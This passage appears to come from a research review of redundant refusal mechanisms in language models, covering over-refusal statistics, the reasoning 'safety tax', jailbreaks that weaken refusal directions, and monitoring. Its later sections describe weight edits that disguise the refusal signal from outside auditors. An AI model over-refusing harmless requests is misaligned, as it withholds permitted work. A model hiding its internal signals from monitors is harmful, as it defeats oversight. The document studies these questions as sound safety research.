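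Over-refusal depends heavily on the utility weight λ, which sets how strongly training penalizes changes to the model's answers to harmless requests. In Gemma 2 2B, raising λ from 0 (no penalty) to 2 increased compliance with harmless requests from 40.8% to 94.5%, with most of the improvement between 0 and 1. Over the same range, the attack success rate rose only from 0.1% to 1.8%.

General accuracy was 60.0% even without the penalty, and 60.5% at λ = 2. Over-refusal therefore barely affects scores on these benchmarks, and a model can do well on them while being much less useful. The benchmarks also do not test long calculations or programming, so the small changes in accuracy are limited evidence that redundancy does little harm to capability.

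Some of the over-refusal is avoidable. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps a model's weight matrices fixed and adds to each one the product of two much smaller trainable matrices. When Coalson and Hong used LoRA on Gemma 2 9B instead of training all the weights, average compliance on XSTest and ordinary requests rose from 86.1% to 94.4%. Compliance on ordinary requests cannot exceed 100%, so XSTest compliance with LoRA was at least 88.8%, compared with 76% after full training. Resistance to jailbreaks was about the same with both methods.

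Coalson and Hong used LoRA for Qwen and Granite, the two models in which over-refusal did not increase. But their ablation tests cover only the two Llama and two Gemma models, so it is unclear whether Qwen and Granite are equally redundant.

### How much of the cost comes from redundancy

Other kinds of safety training also increase over-refusal. The table shows average results for the five models other than Granite after each method Coalson and Hong compared.

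| Training | General accuracy | MT-Bench | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 63.4% | 6.6 | 92.4% |
| Refusing after a harmful opening | 55.4% | 4.9 | 58.8% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 62.7% | 5.6 | 46.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 62.1% | 5.9 | 61.2% |
| DeepRefusal | 62.8% | 5.8 | 59.6% |
| Fail-Closed Alignment | 62.9% | 6.3 | 79.6% |

Fail-Closed Alignment degraded the model least on average on all three measures, although it is the only method that tries to build several independent routes to refusal. Safety training can evidently degrade a model considerably without producing redundancy. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of redundancy, because the methods also differ in their training data and in how they protect ordinary behavior.

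The version of Fail-Closed Alignment that removes only the newest direction in each round is a better control, because everything else stays the same. In Gemma 2 2B, its compliance and accuracy were within about 3% of the full method's, even though it was much less resistant to jailbreaks. Most of the drop in compliance and accuracy in that model therefore seems to come from the additional safety training rather than from redundancy. There is no such comparison for Llama 2 7B or Gemma 2 9B, where over-refusal increased most.

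Fine-tuning models on extended refusals, which explain the topic before declining, modestly reduces their measured capabilities. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose by 10% to 18%. Neither measure detects refusals of harmless requests. Whether extended refusals create redundancy is also uncertain, so these effects may simply come from further fine-tuning.

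The cost of Refusal Aliases, Truong's method of disguising the refusal signal by editing weights, varied much more between models:

| Model | MMLU | GSM8K (math word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 69.1% → 68.8% | 70.2% → 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.1% → 69.3% | 56.2% → 33.6% |

Truong attributes Gemma's larger losses to a larger edit, which replaced four directions in each affected matrix instead of one. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two models also differ in other ways. The losses show that interfering with a few directions can reduce capability even when it creates no backup. Gemma's performance also fell much more in mathematics than in general knowledge, and Coalson and Hong's benchmarks could miss a loss of that kind.

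### The safety tax in reasoning models

Researchers call the loss of reasoning ability after safety training the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the drop in a model's average reasoning score, or zero if the score does not drop.

Safety training can severely reduce a model's reasoning ability. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the reasoning model s1.1-7B on three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each. They measured reasoning as the average score on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge.

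| Safety data | Reasoning, original data | Reasoning, rewritten data | XSTest compliance, original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – | 100% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 81.2% |

None of this training rewarded a backup mechanism, yet the losses were far larger than those from Fail-Closed Alignment. (The models and tests differ, so this does not mean that redundancy would be cheaper in a reasoning model.)

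Xie and colleagues attribute the loss to a mismatch between the safety examples, which other models wrote, and the target model's own way of reasoning. They therefore had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers in its own words before training it on them. This recovered 30 of the 39 points lost with DirectRefusal, while the average safety score fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%. *ThinkSafe (2026)* also has a model generate its own safety data, and reports a better balance between safety and reasoning in Qwen3 and the DeepSeek distilled models.

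Coalson and Hong found a similar effect in Gemma 2 2B, where training on the model's own answers gave 5.6% higher compliance than training on fixed answers from elsewhere. The training data may therefore partly explain why Fail-Closed Alignment loses little capability. A fair estimate of how much redundancy reduces capability requires comparing models trained on data from the same source.

Harmless examples matter as well. When Xie and colleagues trained on only ten harmful examples from the R1-ACT dataset, XSTest compliance was 43.8%, compared with 81.2% for the full dataset, which also includes harmless requests. Over-refusal can thus appear after very little training if the data contains no examples of requests the model should answer.

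Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, propose another cause, that ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights in more directions than safety requires. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to refuse, the weight changes in most layers had a stable rank of about 40 to 100. They then used rank-1 LoRA, which restricts each weight change to the product ba of a column b and a row a. This made three reasoning models about as safe as full fine-tuning did and mostly preserved their reasoning.

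They explain the result with a simplified linear model, in which the loss of an existing capability is roughly proportional to

(rank used − rank needed) / dimension of the existing capability.

For example, if safety needs rank 1 and training uses rank 5, the surplus is 4. A capability that occupies 20 dimensions would lose five times as much as one that occupies 100. If backup routes count as surplus, each would add to the loss, but a high-dimensional capability such as reasoning could tolerate several. The theory does not model redundancy, so this is only an extrapolation.

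The success of rank-1 LoRA does not show that such small updates must leave refusal in one direction, because a rank-1 change in each of 48 layers could write to 48 different directions. LoRA's success also depends on the starting model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found it ineffective for an instruction-tuned model that had no special reasoning training. Wang and colleagues report that LoRA usually gives weaker safety than full fine-tuning.

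Xie and colleagues applied QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, to the original DirectRefusal data, and the model's safety did not improve. With the rewritten data, the same method raised the average safety score from 38.3% to 98.7% and slightly improved reasoning. Since Xue and Mirzasoleiman succeeded with LoRA on DirectRefusal, the QLoRA failure may be due more to the training settings than to the data.

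Sun and colleagues instead look for conflict between the gradients for safety and reasoning. Let g_s and g_r be the gradients of the two losses. If g_s · g_r is negative, a small step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. They remove the conflicting part by replacing the safety gradient with

g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r) / ‖g_r‖²] g_r.

For example, if g_r = (0, 1) and g_s = (3, −1), the corrected safety gradient is (3, 0), which no longer harms reasoning. If g_s is (1, −3), the correction gives (1, 0) and discards about two thirds of the gradient's length. Sun and colleagues therefore favor reasoning examples that conflict least with safety. They report improved safety without a loss of general reasoning in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Similarly, *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning (2026)* estimates the directions in weight space that matter for several general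 abilities and steers safety updates away from them.

These methods show that much of the safety tax is avoidable, but not whether redundancy would bring it back. If the routes that form in later rounds of Fail-Closed Alignment conflict more with reasoning, training in those rounds would either reduce reasoning ability more or, with the corrected gradient, improve safety less. Researchers could test this by measuring the conflict between the safety and reasoning gradients in each round on reasoning models, which Coalson and Hong did not include.

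### What a compact direction makes easier

A single refusal direction also makes a model easier to oversee. Developers can measure its strength with one projection, watch for changes, and adjust it without retraining. Anthropic proposed its persona vectors partly for this kind of monitoring. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* similarly argues that developers could detect low-dimensional misalignment by monitoring a small subspace and correct it by ablating that subspace. Correcting high-dimensional misalignment would risk damaging the model's other abilities.

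Coalson and Hong demonstrated such a repair in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse after a harmful opening. One jailbreak succeeded against this model 82% of the time and weakened its refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring the direction while the model wrote its answer lowered the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The model was vulnerable because its refusals depended on one direction, but that dependence also made the failure easy to diagnose and reverse.

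Redundancy makes the mechanism harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues consider models in which r features distinguish safe from unsafe behavior and no other features differ on average. They prove that the difference in means is a single vector inside the r-dimensional safety subspace, so it misses the other r − 1 dimensions. Their measure of the error is √(r − 1), which is 0 for one direction and 3 for ten, and more data does not reduce it.

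They recommend using a sparse autoencoder to find the relevant features separately, and prove that this can recover the whole subspace if the autoencoder is accurate enough. They initialized LoRA with such a subspace and reached a safety rate of 99.6% in Gemma 2 9B, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning. Several safety directions can therefore remain interpretable with the right tools. But an autoencoder trained on the original model may not have features for directions that Fail-Closed Alignment creates later.

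The last five of the ten directions in Coalson and Hong's Llama 3 8B were barely active on average and are hard to detect. Eight of the ten were significantly more active on harmful requests, so at least three of the last five must carry some signal.

A statistically significant signal can still be too weak for monitoring. If a direction's average activity differs by 0.2 standard deviations between harmful and harmless requests, 200 requests of each kind are just enough to detect the difference. But a monitor using this direction would rank a random harmful request above a random harmless one only about 56% of the time. If the model also refuses through nonlinear operations, as Coalson and Hong suggest, no single direction would fully describe how it refuses.

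Pan and colleagues expect more varied safety data to increase the number of directions that safety training changes and make each one harder to interpret. They suggest studying training in shorter intervals or grouping the examples by subject.

Redundancy can also make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a model refuses when either of two coordinates exceeds 2, and it wrongly refuses a harmless request at (3, 3). Subtracting 2 from the first coordinate gives (1, 3), and the model still refuses because the second coordinate exceeds 2. If the model relied only on the first coordinate, the same change would fix the error.

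Experiments suggest that more robust refusal is also more closely tied to other abilities. In Coalson and Hong's neuron tests, disabling refusal reduced general accuracy more in the trained models than in the originals. Abu Shairah and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction lowered MMLU scores by about 5 points in two of their three extended-refusal models, compared with about 1 point in the original versions. The third lost only 0.5 points. This connection protects refusal from removal, but it may also make it harder for developers to adjust refusal without side effects.

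### A three-way trade-off

Nguyen and colleagues propose that safety training should achieve three things:

- **Distributed refusal:** refusal does not depend on a few components.
- **Separability:** steering the model toward safety preserves its general capability.
- **Fine correction:** small, local changes can correct the model's safety behavior.

None of the three training methods they compared (SFT, SFT with reasoning, and ORPO) achieved all three, which they call a trilemma.

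The evidence on separability comes from steering the models and testing them on 200 MMLU questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, capability collapsed after all three kinds of training:

| Steering strength | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 28.5% |
| 5 | 16.5% | 24.5% | 11.5% |
| 10 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Random guessing among four options would give 25%, so scores near zero mean that the model had largely stopped giving usable answers. Steering hardly changed Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, which stayed at 53% to 55% after SFT, 40% to 44% after SFT with reasoning, and 45% to 47% after ORPO. Qwen3-8B fell in between, and its results depended on which layers the researchers steered. Separability therefore depended more on the model than on the training method.

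How well steering corrects a model also depends on how much of the model is steered. In Gemma trained on reasoning, steering several layers toward refusal lowered the attack success rate by up to 18.8 percentage points. Steering a single attention head had little effect in the SFT version, and in the ORPO version it caused more over-refusal than steering whole layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that when refusal is spread across many components, the others compensate for a change to one head.

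That explanation does not support a trade-off between distributed refusal and fine correction, because local changes did not work in Llama after SFT, where refusal was concentrated and one attention head stood out. Steering that head made the model repeat single tokens or the question. In Qwen, the heads had too little influence for the researchers to try this kind of correction. The experiments thus show that steering one head is a poor way to correct refusal, whether it is concentrated or distributed.

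The Gemma ORPO model comes close to having all three properties. Its refusal was spread over many components, its MMLU accuracy held up under steering, and steering several layers reduced over-refusal by about a third with little loss of safety. Nguyen and colleagues say that it fails separability because it refused many harmless requests. Over-refusal is a real cost, but they define separability by whether the model loses capability under steering, which is a different matter.

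Their results cover three training methods in models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and do not prove that the properties are incompatible. Small differences should be interpreted cautiously, because 18 of 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma ORPO model. They measured how refusal is spread over components, so it remains unclear whether redundancy across directions involves the same trade-off. Running their steering and correction experiments on the Fail-Closed models would help answer that question.

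### Whether harmfulness stays readable

Monitoring may be possible even without a compact refusal mechanism. Zhao and colleagues found that chat models represent harmfulness and refusal along different directions. A model could therefore refuse through several routes while keeping a clear signal that a request is harmful, and a monitor could read that signal without tracking every route. Redundancy would then make refusal harder to explain and correct but would not prevent oversight.

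The available evidence only partly supports this idea. The first five refusal directions in the trained Llama 3 8B still carry information about harm, but jailbreaks weaken all five. A useful monitor must detect a harmful request even when the model is about to answer it.

In Abu Shairah and colleagues' models, extended-refusal training alone reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 33% in Llama 2 7B, 21% in Qwen 2.5 3B and 2% in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. A smaller distance may not make the two groups harder to tell apart, because the variation within each group may also have shrunk. A probe's accuracy on new prompts would be a better measure of how well they can be told apart.

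Methods that hide the refusal direction could interfere with monitoring more directly. After INSEP, for example, a monitor that reads only the difference in means would lose much of its signal. Truong intends developers to apply Refusal Aliases before they release a model's weights. Developers could keep the original version for comparison, but outside auditors would have only the disguised one.

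Neither Coalson and Hong nor Abu Shairah and colleagues tested a harmfulness probe on their trained models. Researchers could train one probe on the original model and another on the redundant model, using activations at the end of the user's request. They could then test both probes on new requests and jailbreaks, including some that the redundant model answers. If the original probe fails on the redundant model but the new one works, redundancy has moved the harmfulness signal without destroying it, and developers would need to retrain their monitors. If both fail, the signal may no longer be linearly readable at that position.
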